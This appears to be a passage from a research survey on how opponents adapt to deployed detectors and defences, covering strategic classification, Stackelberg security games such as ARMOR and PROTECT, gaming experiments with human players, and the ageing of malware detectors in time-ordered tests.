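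Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show breaks, because the teachers who graded them raised some scores to just above the cutoffs. The breaks disappeared after reforms largely ended this practice. The teachers knew the rule and fully controlled the scores, whereas borrowers only partly control theirs. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if people make small errors when aiming for a cutoff, the overall response becomes smooth again and stable models exist.

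Professional fraudsters may be more like the teachers. They can choose most details of a payment, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often work out a secret rule by observing its decisions. Suppose one trick earns a gang $1,000 a week, minus the share the bank's detector catches, and a second trick would earn $400. The gang keeps using the first trick until the detector catches 60% of those payments, then switches completely. Improving the detector from 59% to 61% would change nearly all of the gang's payments.

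If the bank then retrained the detector only on the newest data, it could stop catching the first trick, and the gang could go back to it. Keeping examples of both tricks in the training data prevents this. A gang with a fixed set of tricks would eventually run out of ones the detector can't catch, so the detector would have to learn each trick only once.

### Opponents who invent new methods

An invention changes the distribution map, so deploying the same model again produces different data. Suppose a company starts renting out books for $1 each. Parents who value a place at $1,000 can now add almost 1,000 books. Every family can then reach the cutoff of 200, so the school has to raise it to 1,100. The school still knows which homes it is looking for, but its knowledge of parents' costs is out of date.

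Inventions count as outside change in Lee and Zrnic's model, so the same arithmetic applies. If one invention moves the stable model by 10 units and the contraction factor is 0.6, five rounds of retraining bring the detector within 1 unit of it. If an opponent invented something once every ten rounds, the detector would therefore be close to the stable model much of the time. If an equally large invention came every round, the bound on the distance would settle at 25 units. Even a large jump does only temporary harm if it happens once, so the recurring harm depends on how often opponents invent compared with how often the developer can retrain.

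But fraudsters often look for new methods because a detector has started to catch them. Lee and Zrnic assume that the deployed model doesn't affect *P*ₜ, so their bound can't show how much faster fraudsters would invent new methods in response to a better detector.

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) gives a method for institutions that don't know people's costs. Even if an adversary chooses who turns up, the method's average loss is guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, allowing for how people would have responded to that rule. This guarantee is weak when fraudsters change their methods every month, because the best single rule for the whole year may still miss most of the fraud.

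The Lucas critique, which doesn't depend on smoothness, implies that data gathered under one detector aren't enough to predict how opponents will respond to the next. A developer also needs to know what the opponents want, what they can find out about the detector, and how difficult or expensive it would be for them to change their methods.

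## Theory of defences that anticipate the attacker's reply

A defender who knows what attackers want and what they can find out may be able to work out their reply before choosing a defence, rather than learning from it after an attack. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for guards and patrols, where the attacker chooses from a list of places.

### One guard and two targets

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender has fewer guards than targets, and an attacker picks one target. The defender commits to a randomised schedule that puts a guard at each target *i* with probability *c*ᵢ. These probabilities can't add up to more than the number of guards. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, but can't tell where the guards will be on a given day.

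If the attacker gains *r*ᵢ from an unguarded target and *p*ᵢ from a guarded one, an attack on target *i* is worth on average:

*U*ᵢ = (1 − *c*ᵢ)*r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The attacker's best reply is to attack the target with the highest *U*ᵢ. The defender has its own payoffs for each outcome, and chooses the schedule that leaves it best off after the attacker's best reply. Theorists call this pair of choices a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. "Strong" means that an attacker who finds several targets equally good is assumed to pick the one that hurts the defender least.

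*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker. We will call them a jeweller's and a bookshop. A guarded shop is worth nothing to the attacker, and we assume for now that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

If all past attacks were on the jeweller's, a defender who follows the data guards it every day. The attacker switches to the bookshop and gains 1. If the defender then moves the guard to the bookshop, the attacker goes back to the jeweller's and gains 3. A defender who always guards the site of the last attack loses 2 per attack on average, twice as much as one who keeps the guard at the jeweller's.

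Now suppose the guard spends a share *c* of days, chosen at random, at the jeweller's. The attacker then gains 3(1 − *c*) on average by attacking the jeweller's and *c* by attacking the bookshop. Both gains are 0.75 when *c* is 75%. Raising *c* increases the gain at the bookshop, and lowering it increases the gain at the jeweller's, so no schedule can guarantee an average loss below 0.75.

| Days at the jeweller's | Gain at the jeweller's | Gain at the bookshop (worth 1) | Gain at the bookshop (worth 2) |
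|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The defender doesn't have to revise the 75% schedule when attacks move from one shop to the other, because it already allows for both. But suppose the bookshop starts selling rare books and its value to the attacker rises to 2. The defender then loses 1.5 under the old schedule, but would lose only 1.2 under the best one, which guards the jeweller's 60% of the time. So 0.45 of the extra loss is unavoidable, because there is more to steal, and the other 0.3 comes from using an outdated schedule and continues until somebody notices the change.

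Anticipation therefore protects the defender against replies it can foresee, but not against changes to the game itself. Some of those changes leave the best schedule the same. If both shops doubled in value, the attacker would gain twice as much, but 75% would still be best.

The model also assumes that attackers watch before they act. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that a game in which both sides move at once may sometimes be more realistic. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the two kinds of game have the same solution, as De Nittis and Trovò (2018) note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, so the best schedule is the same in both.

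### Airports, flights and harbours

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on a security game, to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes it as the first operational use of game theory in security, as far as its authors know. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and rotated it in a fixed sequence, so an observant attacker could have predicted where it would be.

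Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, reviewed the evidence that ARMOR worked. In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams on a uniformly random one. This comparison assumes that attackers have the payoffs the model gives them. Laboratory games with human players also favoured ARMOR, as did security experts. Police found firearms at seven stops in January 2009, but nobody knows how many weapons they missed. A bigger budget had also let them run several checkpoints at once, so they would probably have found more weapons under any schedule.

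Taylor and colleagues found no good measure of what ARMOR cost or how many attacks it deterred. They count an attacker going elsewhere as a success for the airport, but this may only be displacement, which moves the harm to a less defended target. The police were satisfied enough to keep using ARMOR for ten years, according to *AI for Social Impact*.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009 to assign armed marshals to flights, and adopted it after an internal review. *Security Applications*, by Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, describes the assignment problem as involving thousands of staff and tens of thousands of flights. Deterrence was again hard to measure. *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024), a statement to Congress by the government's auditors, GAO, notes that in 2017 the agency in charge of the marshals had no way to assess whether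 its security measures deterred attacks. The agency later commissioned studies, including one on how adversaries change their plans in response to security measures.

The US Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (*PROTECT*, 2012) compared patrol records from before and after it was introduced. Patrols had been frequent on one day of the week and rare on another, and this pattern disappeared. A team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported illegal activity for the first time, although the Coast Guard had no more boats than before. But crews had received better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the schedule.

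*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges that all three systems could be evaluated only to a limited extent. The evaluations mostly show that randomised schedules are practical and less predictable than those drawn up by hand. They provide little evidence of how fast such a schedule goes out of date. The closest test was a calculation by Taylor and colleagues, who made successful attacks four times as damaging in ARMOR's model. The best schedule stayed the same with one checkpoint or three and changed slightly with two. Taylor and colleagues also warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule completely.

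### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR modelled attackers as always choosing the best target. PROTECT was the first deployed system to use quantal response instead, a model in which people make mistakes but make worse ones less often. The probability of an attack on target *i* is proportional to *e* raised to the power *λU*ᵢ, where *U*ᵢ is the attacker's expected utility from attacking that target. If *λ* is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

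In the example with the two shops, suppose the bookshop is worth 1 again and *λ* is 1. The best schedule then guards the jeweller's about 88% of the time. The bookshop becomes the better target, with an expected value to the attacker of 0.88 against 0.36 for the jeweller's, but the attacker picks it only 63% of the time. The defender's average loss is 0.69, which is 0.06 less than under the old schedule. This gain relies on the attacker making mistakes. If the attacker turns out to be perfectly rational, or has stopped making mistakes, the loss is 0.88, which is 0.13 more than under the old schedule.

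Boston had no record of terrorist attacks from which to estimate *λ*. An and colleagues consulted Coast Guard experts and settled on a range from 0.5 (nearly random choice) to 4 (nearly perfect choice). They chose 1.5 because schedules based on it did best on average across that range in simulations. They describe the choice of *λ* as a complex issue that needs more work.

A later variant, subjective utility quantal response, replaces the average gain *U*ᵢ with a weighted sum of factors the attacker can see, such as how often guards visit, the reward and the penalty. Researchers fit the weights to past attacks. This makes the model more realistic, but the weights may become outdated.

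### How many attacks a defender must see

In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019), Perrault, Wilder and colleagues recount that early systems took attackers' preferences from expert judgement, which machine learning later replaced in domains with many attacks. The main such domain is poaching, because poachers leave snares that rangers can find.

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many observed attacks are enough to learn how attackers respond. For a version of the weighted-sum model, the number grows roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is the number of targets, so doubling the targets a little more than doubles the data needed. They also studied a much more flexible model, which assumes only that small changes in the schedule cause small changes in behaviour. The main term in the bound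 for this model is *T*^(*T*+1)/*α*^*T*, where *α* is the error the defender will tolerate. With *α* at 0.1, going from two targets to three multiplies this term by about a hundred.

These are guarantees for the worst case, and the flexible model did predict poaching in a Ugandan national park better than the simple one. But a flexible model needs a longer training window, so drift reduces its accuracy more when attackers change their habits.

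Sinha and colleagues show that to find a schedule close to the best one, a defender also needs to have seen how attackers respond to a variety of schedules, including some near the best. Thousands of attacks against one schedule aren't a substitute. This is another case of the Lucas critique, and the remedy is to vary the schedule on purpose. De Nittis and Trovò describe a result showing that observing responses to just three schedules is enough if attackers don't adapt and their preferences have a simple linear form.

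A model that predicts attacks more accurately can still lead to a worse defence. Perrault and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets, worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the attacker. The best schedule splits the guard's time between the first two. A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still chooses that schedule, while one whose estimates are more accurate but slightly too high for the third target wastes some of the guard's time there. Perrault and colleagues therefore train the model to produce good schedules instead of accurate predictions. This helps most when data are scarce, as they would be soon after attackers change their behaviour.

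### Repeated play without a fixed model

A defender can also manage without predicting who will attack next. In no-regret learning, the defender adjusts the schedule after every attack so that, over many attacks, the average loss is hardly worse than that of the best fixed schedule in hindsight. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) presents methods of this kind for security games. Their guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses which attacker comes next, as long as every attacker is of a type the defender has listed.

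As with the similar guarantee for strategic classification, the best fixed choice may be a poor one if the game changes. Suppose the bookshop is worth 1 for the first half of the year and 2 for the second, and the defender again loses whatever the attacker gains. The best fixed schedule is to spend 75% of the time at the jeweller's all year, which loses 1.125 on average. A defender who switched to 60% on the day the value changed would lose only 0.975 on average.

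The theory also assumes that attackers care only about the current attack. A patient attacker might accept a worse result today to teach the defender something false.

### Misleading a defender who learns

Gan and colleagues show how this could work with a version of the example in which the defender loses 1 if either target is successfully attacked, but the attacker still values them at 3 and 1. The defender's best schedule is still 75% and 25%. Both targets then give the attacker an expected gain of 0.75, so by the assumption about ties the attacker picks the jeweller's, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25.

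Now suppose the defender doesn't know the attacker's values at first and tries to learn them by testing different schedules. The attacker responds to each schedule as if the jeweller's were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both shops are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker keeps robbing the jeweller's, gaining 1.5 per attack while the defender loses 0.5. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the shops equally could behave the same way.

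Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always achieve its best possible result by misleading the defender into a maximin schedule, the one that is safest when the defender knows nothing about what attackers want. The defender then gains nothing from learning, since it could have calculated that schedule before collecting any data. Deployment experience of this kind is false when the defender collects it, rather than becoming outdated later.

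Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule for turning what the data seem to show into a schedule. For example, the defender could guard the bookshop one percentage point less than the data recommend. An attacker who pretends to value both shops equally would then have to rob the bookshop to keep up the pretence, and would gain only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. For a finite list of attacker types, they give an efficient way to find the best policy, under which no attacker gains by lying. If the defender has no such list, they suggest that the defender add some randomness when choosing which of the tied targets to steer the attacker towards, so that a liar can't count on a particular one.

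In randomly generated games, a defender who ignored manipulation usually lost very little. The loss was much larger when attackers could pretend to be a type whose gains exactly equal the defender's losses, and the best policy then recovered most of it. The analysis leaves out what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning, and assumes that the attacker keeps pretending forever.

Both assumptions suit a single organised opponent better than a crowd. If one poacher among hundreds passes up good sites to mislead the rangers, that poacher alone loses the catch from those sites, while the others share the benefit. A gang responsible for most of the fraud at one bank would have a better reason to mislead the bank.

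### Spam filters that expect a reply

Machine learning researchers applied similar reasoning to spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest changes that will get a message past the filter. The filter's designer works out those changes, then checks whether each incoming message could be a disguised version of one the filter would have blocked.

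Suppose a filter gives each message a spam score and blocks those that score 10 or more. Each harmless word added to a message lowers its score by 1, and spammers can add at most three before the advert stops making sense. Spam that would have scored 12 can then get through with a score of 9. A designer who expects this can lower the cutoff to 7, which catches all the disguised spam but also blocks genuine messages that score between 7 and 10. The method of Dalvi and colleagues is more selective. It treats a message that scores 9 as suspicious if it contains three harmless words, but not if it contains none, because it could not have been disguised in this way.

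Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer responds to the original filter without expecting the designer to adjust it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) drops the second assumption. In its model, the designer chooses the filter that will do best after spammers have seen it and rewritten their messages at some cost. Later work on strategic classification used the same order of moves. In one example, a school chooses its admissions rule knowing that parents may buy books to get a child admitted.

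A spam filter that anticipates spammers' replies doesn't need retraining when they start adding words. But a new trick that changes spammers' costs, such as putting the text in an image, outdates the filter's calculation, as cheap book rentals did the school's.

### Options that nobody listed

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the defender must list the attacker's options in advance. Pita and colleagues write that a security game needs "well-defined actions and payoffs", and that for the air marshals this could mean specifying hundreds of thousands of numbers. They automated much of the work, but still found it very labour-intensive.

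Suppose the defender has overlooked a third shop on the street, a phone shop worth 2 to the attacker. The guard never goes there, so the attacker gains 2 every time, however the defender divides the guard's time between the other two shops. Once the defender includes the phone shop, the best schedule is 60% at the jeweller's and 40% at the phone shop, and the loss falls to 1.2. The omission therefore adds 0.8 to the loss per attack, compared with 0.3 for the wrong estimate of the bookshop's value.

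Researchers have responded with robust optimisation, which looks for schedules that do reasonably well even if the model is wrong. A defender who knows only that the bookshop is worth between 1 and 2 can prepare for the worst case by guarding the jeweller's 60% of the time, and will never lose more than 1.2. The defender can instead minimise the largest possible regret. Guarding the jeweller's 69% of the time keeps the loss within 0.18 of the best achievable, whatever the bookshop's true value in that range. That schedule would still work fairly well after the bookshop's change of stock, without any relearning, but the defender would lose somewhat more than necessary in the meantime.

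Other robust methods deal with attackers who don't behave as expected. De Nittis and Trovò describe MATCH, an algorithm that limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker doesn't choose the best reply. For each unit of gain the attacker gives up by choosing a different target, the defender's result worsens by at most *β* units, a limit the defender sets beforehand.

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) propose quantal response to protect against a wrong model of the attacker, and find that much of its value comes from ties, where the attacker has no reason to prefer one target over another. In the version of the example where the defender loses 1 at either shop, the standard theory predicts a loss of 0.25 because it assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. An attacker who tosses a coin instead causes an average loss of 0.5. The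 best schedules in security games often create such ties because they make several targets equally unattractive.

In simulated attacks on a network of 16 machines, schedules based on quantal response beat standard ones by 0.03 to 0.49 points, on scores of about −77. The paper's headline gains of 46 to 175% come from separate tests with other settings. In another version of the same network, the tied targets differed much more in how badly an attack would hurt the defender, and the standard schedule scored about 17 points lower than its model predicted. Against some attackers who usually or always chose the target that the standard theory predicts, the quantal-response schedules scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower than the standard ones.

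All of these methods protect against wrong numbers or wrong assumptions about behaviour, but the defender still has to know which targets exist. This is usually easy for an airport, where the number of terminals rarely changes and a new one takes years to build. A bank can't list every trick that fraudsters might invent, but it can list what it has to lose, and some defences limit those losses directly. A daily limit on transfers, for example, caps the loss even from a trick that nobody has thought of yet, but it also stops honest customers from making large payments.

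## Experiments with people who try to beat the system

The defences in the last section rest on assumptions about how attackers choose. Experimenters can test these assumptions by paying people to play the attacker. They can also set similar people against different defences to see which works best, which is rarely possible with real criminals.

### Predicting which target people attack

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, ran such tests with 547 people, who played 11,102 games. In the main game, modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, three guards protected eight targets. Players saw the reward and penalty at each target and the probability of meeting a guard there, then chose one target to attack. The first players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.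 They earned a dollar plus a bonus based on how well they did.

Standard quantal response assumes that attackers favour targets with a higher average gain but make mistakes. Its predictions were statistically consistent with these players' choices in only 8 of 100 sets of rewards and penalties. The later variant, which uses a weighted sum of guard probability, reward and penalty, was consistent in 51, although its weights came from only 33 people playing ten games. Under those weights, raising the chance of meeting a guard by ten percentage points deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, on a scale that went up to 10.

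The better forecasts also led to better defences. Nguyen and colleagues compared schedules based on the weighted-sum model with those of MATCH, the robust method that limits the damage from attackers' mistakes without trying to predict them. The model-based schedules did significantly better in 13 of 22 games and significantly worse in one. In an earlier test, MATCH had beaten standard quantal response, so modelling the attacker helped only once the model was good enough. When the researchers gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned how cautious it was, the model-based schedules won five games and lost three. Much of the advantage therefore came from knowing how people choose, and a robust method can use that knowledge too. The researchers had also picked games in which the methods produced clearly different schedules, so the gap in a typical game would probably be smaller.

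The researchers then tested the schedules on current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the online workers, but schedules based on the online workers' behavior still significantly outperformed schedules that assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Their advantage over MATCH was more limited. This is some evidence that a defender can learn from non-experts before facing experts, though the experts were still playing a simple game in which they could see all the odds.

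A single set of weights also hides differences between people. In a game about opportunistic crime, *Know Your Adversary* found that players fell into several groups that responded differently to the defence. If the mix of groups changes, a model of the average attacker can become wrong even if no individual has changed.

### Attackers who learn from earlier rounds

Those experiments treated each game separately. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, had the same people attack repeatedly. Online workers played poachers trying to snare a hippopotamus in a park divided into 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. A coloured map showed the probability of meeting a ranger in each cell. After each round, the researchers refitted their model of the poachers to the attacks so far and computed a new patrol schedule.

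Each group played five rounds over an average of 2.3 weeks. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and an average of 38 finished, earning about $7.60 each. Because the researchers used a new group for each defence method and each arrangement of animals, the whole study took 46 weeks of play.

The weighted-sum model that had worked well in the airport game went badly wrong here. Fitted to 48 players' first-round choices, it gave guard probability a positive weight, which implied that poachers were attracted to rangers. The players actually avoided the most heavily guarded cells but were willing to enter moderately guarded ones. Kar and colleagues proved that a defender who believed such a model would stop randomising and guard the same cells every time. They fixed this by adjusting the model to distort probabilities as players seemed to, exaggerating high risks and playing down low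 and medium ones.

Players also reacted to their earlier results. According to De Nittis and Trovò, attackers who succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose a similar one in the next round, and those who failed tended to avoid similar targets. Kar and colleagues built this pattern into a model called SHARP. In each round, it scores each kind of target by successes minus failures, divided by the number of attacks, and then it averages the scores over rounds. If eight of ten attacks succeed in one round and three of ten in the next, the scores are 0.6 and −0.4, and the average is 0.1. For kinds of target that attackers have not yet seen, the model estimates scores from the most similar kinds they have seen.

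A perfectly rational player would have had no reason to behave like this. The map already showed the true risk in each cell, and the rangers' positions were random, so a player could learn nothing about the next attempt from escaping once. The players were adapting out of habit, which a defender could exploit.

Schedules based on SHARP did best in every round, and their lead was largest in the early ones. Several rival methods did poorly at first, and some never recovered. Simple models designed for one-off games did better than newer ones designed for repeated play. Kar and colleagues blame the early losses more on the data's lack of variety than on a shortage of data, as attackers had responded to only a few kinds of target. SHARP schedules also did best in a later experiment in which wildlife security experts at an Indonesian national park played the poachers.

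Early losses matter more if they recur. A round in a real park could last weeks or months, and Kar and colleagues point out that parks change. At Murchison Falls in Uganda, for example, an oil refinery was under construction and conservationists were reintroducing rhinos. The researchers suggest that the defender may have to start again after four or five rounds. A method that took three rounds to become reliable would then be unreliable more than half the time, however long the rangers used it. A good model of the attacker reduces the losses after each restart, but the defender still has to restart.

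### Fare evaders and poachers

Researchers can't run controlled experiments on terrorists, but they can run them on people who travel without a ticket. They did this with TRUSTS, a program for scheduling patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. *Human-Agent Decision-making* calls the TRUSTS evaluation the largest field test of security games by duration and number of officers. For fare evasion, the researchers compared game-theoretic schedules with random ones that officers could improve using their current knowledge of the situation. The game-theoretic schedules still did significantly better.

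This is stronger evidence than the airport and harbour evaluations, because the offenders were real and there was a direct comparison. But *Human-Agent Decision-making* does not measure whether fare evaders adapted. A schedule can catch more of them because it accounts for how they will respond, or simply because it sends officers to better places. To tell these apart, someone would have to run the schedule long enough for evaders to get used to it, then check whether they changed their routes or travel times.

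Tests of poaching prediction face the same difficulty. If rangers patrol the areas that a model rates as risky and find many snares, the model has correctly predicted where poachers were already setting them, which is a measure of detection. If the rangers then find fewer snares on later visits, the poachers may have given up or moved to areas that the rangers no longer visit. Rangers could find out whether the poachers had moved only by patrolling supposedly safe areas, which would leave less time for the areas where they expect to find snares.

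### Paying people to fool an algorithm

In the most direct test of anticipation, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers modelled it on apps that analyse phone use to decide whether to lend people money. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from such an app at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so their app instead paid people according to a guess about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) "if the app guesses that you are a high income earner".

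The experiment lasted 27 weeks and ended in January 2020. The first 19 weeks were for recruiting people and measuring how easily they could change each behaviour. In some weeks the app paid them just for taking part, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others it offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call received.

To turn the responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by an amount *x* costs a person ½*cx*² in money and effort. Someone who earns *b* per unit then gains *bx* − ½*cx*², which is largest when *x* = *b*/*c*, so *c* is roughly the payment per unit divided by the change it causes. With payments in US cents, they estimated *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. At these values, paying one cent per text or call would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only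 two extra calls.

Gaming does damage because some people find it easier than others. If everyone could send 29 extra texts equally easily, the rule could simply subtract them. But the tenth of participants who were best at gaming found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the worst tenth did, so a high number of texts could reflect skill at gaming instead of income. The anticipating rule allowed for this by relying less on behaviours that were easy to change. When the model left out unexplained differences between people, it predicted which rules would work no better than assuming that nobody would react.

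The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard statistical method that keeps only a few useful predictors. For income, it added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added a little for texts received. The anticipating rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents, and replaced the reward for texts received with a small penalty for evening texts.

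In the last eight weeks, participants faced one rule or the other. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them), averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

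| | Ordinary rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody reacted | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Actual, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Predicted, formula disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised the error by 23%. Switching to the anticipating rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Among people who knew the formula, the anticipating rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was only 5% and could easily have been chance. If nobody had reacted, the anticipating rule would have been slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

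The model predicted the anticipating rule's error quite well but greatly overestimated the ordinary rule's error. It was therefore more useful for avoiding rules that people could easily game than for forecasting how much gaming would occur.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the anticipating rule also did better among people whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in the formula, so its advantage didn't depend on earlier data from the same people practising. But they also report that they chose which characteristics to guess partly because the two rules differed on them. The advantage would probably be smaller for a characteristic chosen at random.

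Keeping the formula secret protected the ordinary rule surprisingly well. When participants didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction. Those trying to look rich made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though the changes were too small to rule out chance. When participants could see the formula, about three quarters of the changes went in the direction that paid. However, each challenge lasted only six days and payment came afterwards, so participants had little opportunity to work out a secret rule by trial and error.

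Björkegren and colleagues also used the measured costs to simulate repeated retraining of the ordinary rule. After about four rounds, the rule was nearly as accurate as the anticipating rule, but then it got worse. For guessing intelligence, it eventually became less accurate than before any retraining. In this simulation, anticipation replaced several rounds of retraining and avoided a process that never stabilized. However, it required an experiment before deployment that took months.

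### From players to professional opponents

Participants in Nairobi had less to gain than the $10 offer suggests. Based on the estimated costs, a typical person who saw the ordinary income formula would send about 11 fewer texts and make one more call that week, which would earn them about five cents. A fraudster can gain far more. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a scammer who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a single day. That lender's formula was also secret, but the scammer had the time and motive to work it out.

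Higher stakes and more time would probably lead to more gaming, which by itself could make anticipation more valuable. In the experiment, the anticipating rule helped most when people knew how to respond. But more time also allows opponents to find moves that nobody has measured. Players in the security games couldn't do this, because they could only pick a target from the list. Participants in Nairobi had somewhat more freedom because they could use their phones however they liked, but each formula covered at most three behaviours.

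The researchers also asked 171 people outside the experiment, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. One of them pointed out that anyone paid by the second for calls could phone a friend and leave the line open all day. Participants had hardly changed their average call length, so the model treated it as one of the hardest behaviours to fake. A rule that anticipates manipulation shifts weight towards such behaviours, but call length could become one of the easiest to manipulate if the trick spread.

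Surveys like this one may be a cheaper way to keep such a rule current. The survey's predictions of manipulation costs correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In simulations, rules based on these predictions still achieved about four fifths of the anticipating rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence. Designers could also update the costs directly when a known price changes, for example if a phone company made texts free.

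## Tests that train on the past and score on the future

Public archives of malware, software written to do harm, record what real opponents do over a much longer period than any experiment with paid players. They hold millions of dated files, many written to get past the detectors of the time. Researchers can train a detector on files from one year, stop updating it, and measure how well it does on files from later years.

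### Why the order of the data matters

A common way to test a detector is to shuffle all the files, train on most of them and test on the rest. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that this hides how detectors get worse over time. The study used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malware, to test two well-known detectors. DREBIN looks for features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at the calls between functions in its code. Both were scored by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is the harmonic mean of the share of malware a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are right.

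With shuffled data, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training data, including families that didn't exist yet when some of the test files appeared. A detector in real use has no such preview. Distance in time alone doesn't explain the lower scores, because DREBIN scored 0.76 when it learned from later apps and had to recognise earlier ones. Newer malware includes variants of old families, so it teaches a detector a good deal about the past, but old malware teaches it less about the future. (Part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.58 may have another cause, since the shuffled test also let the detector train on more data.)

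Pendlebury and colleagues add two more rules for a fair test. Malware and harmless apps must come from the same period, or the detector may just learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test data must also contain a realistic proportion of malware. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malware, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 2 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89. When the researchers used 90% malware for both training and testing, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96, and the ageing seemed to disappear.

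The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the detectors in the study, up to 0.99, but its performance declined fastest over time. A neural network that used DREBIN's features did about as well as DREBIN on shuffled data but scored 0.64 in the time-ordered test.

### How fast malware detectors age

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test in *LAMDA* to over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one, which combined many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.97 on apps from the same two years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on average for 2018 to 2025. Over these three periods, the share of malware it missed rose from 2% to 51% to 64%. Its false alarms became rarer, so nearly all of the drop in F1 came from missed malware.

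Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The last fall is hard to interpret because the archive contained little recent malware that met the researchers' criteria. For 2025 they had 23 malicious apps and 44,640 harmless ones. Even if the detector caught all 23, its average false-alarm rate for the later years would give an F1 below 0.1. Some of the apparent ageing therefore comes from the changing proportion of malware, an effect the rules in *TESSERACT* were meant to exclude.

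On an older set of Android apps, the same method scored 0.86 one year after training, 0.67 after two years, and an average of 0.68 over the following four. Almost all of the decline came in the first two years, so the yearly rate of decline over that period would have been a poor forecast of the next four.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the original study, found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. But a small change in overall accuracy can hide a larger problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of Windows files and tested it on each later month. Its ability to rank malware above harmless files hardly changed, but the alarm threshold, set to flag 0.1% of harmless files, flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families the detector had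 never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the detector caught 70 to 96% of it, compared with 97 to 99% of malware from known families. In the last two months, the detector missed 3.8% of all malware, while a version retrained every month missed 0.5%.

### What updating recovers

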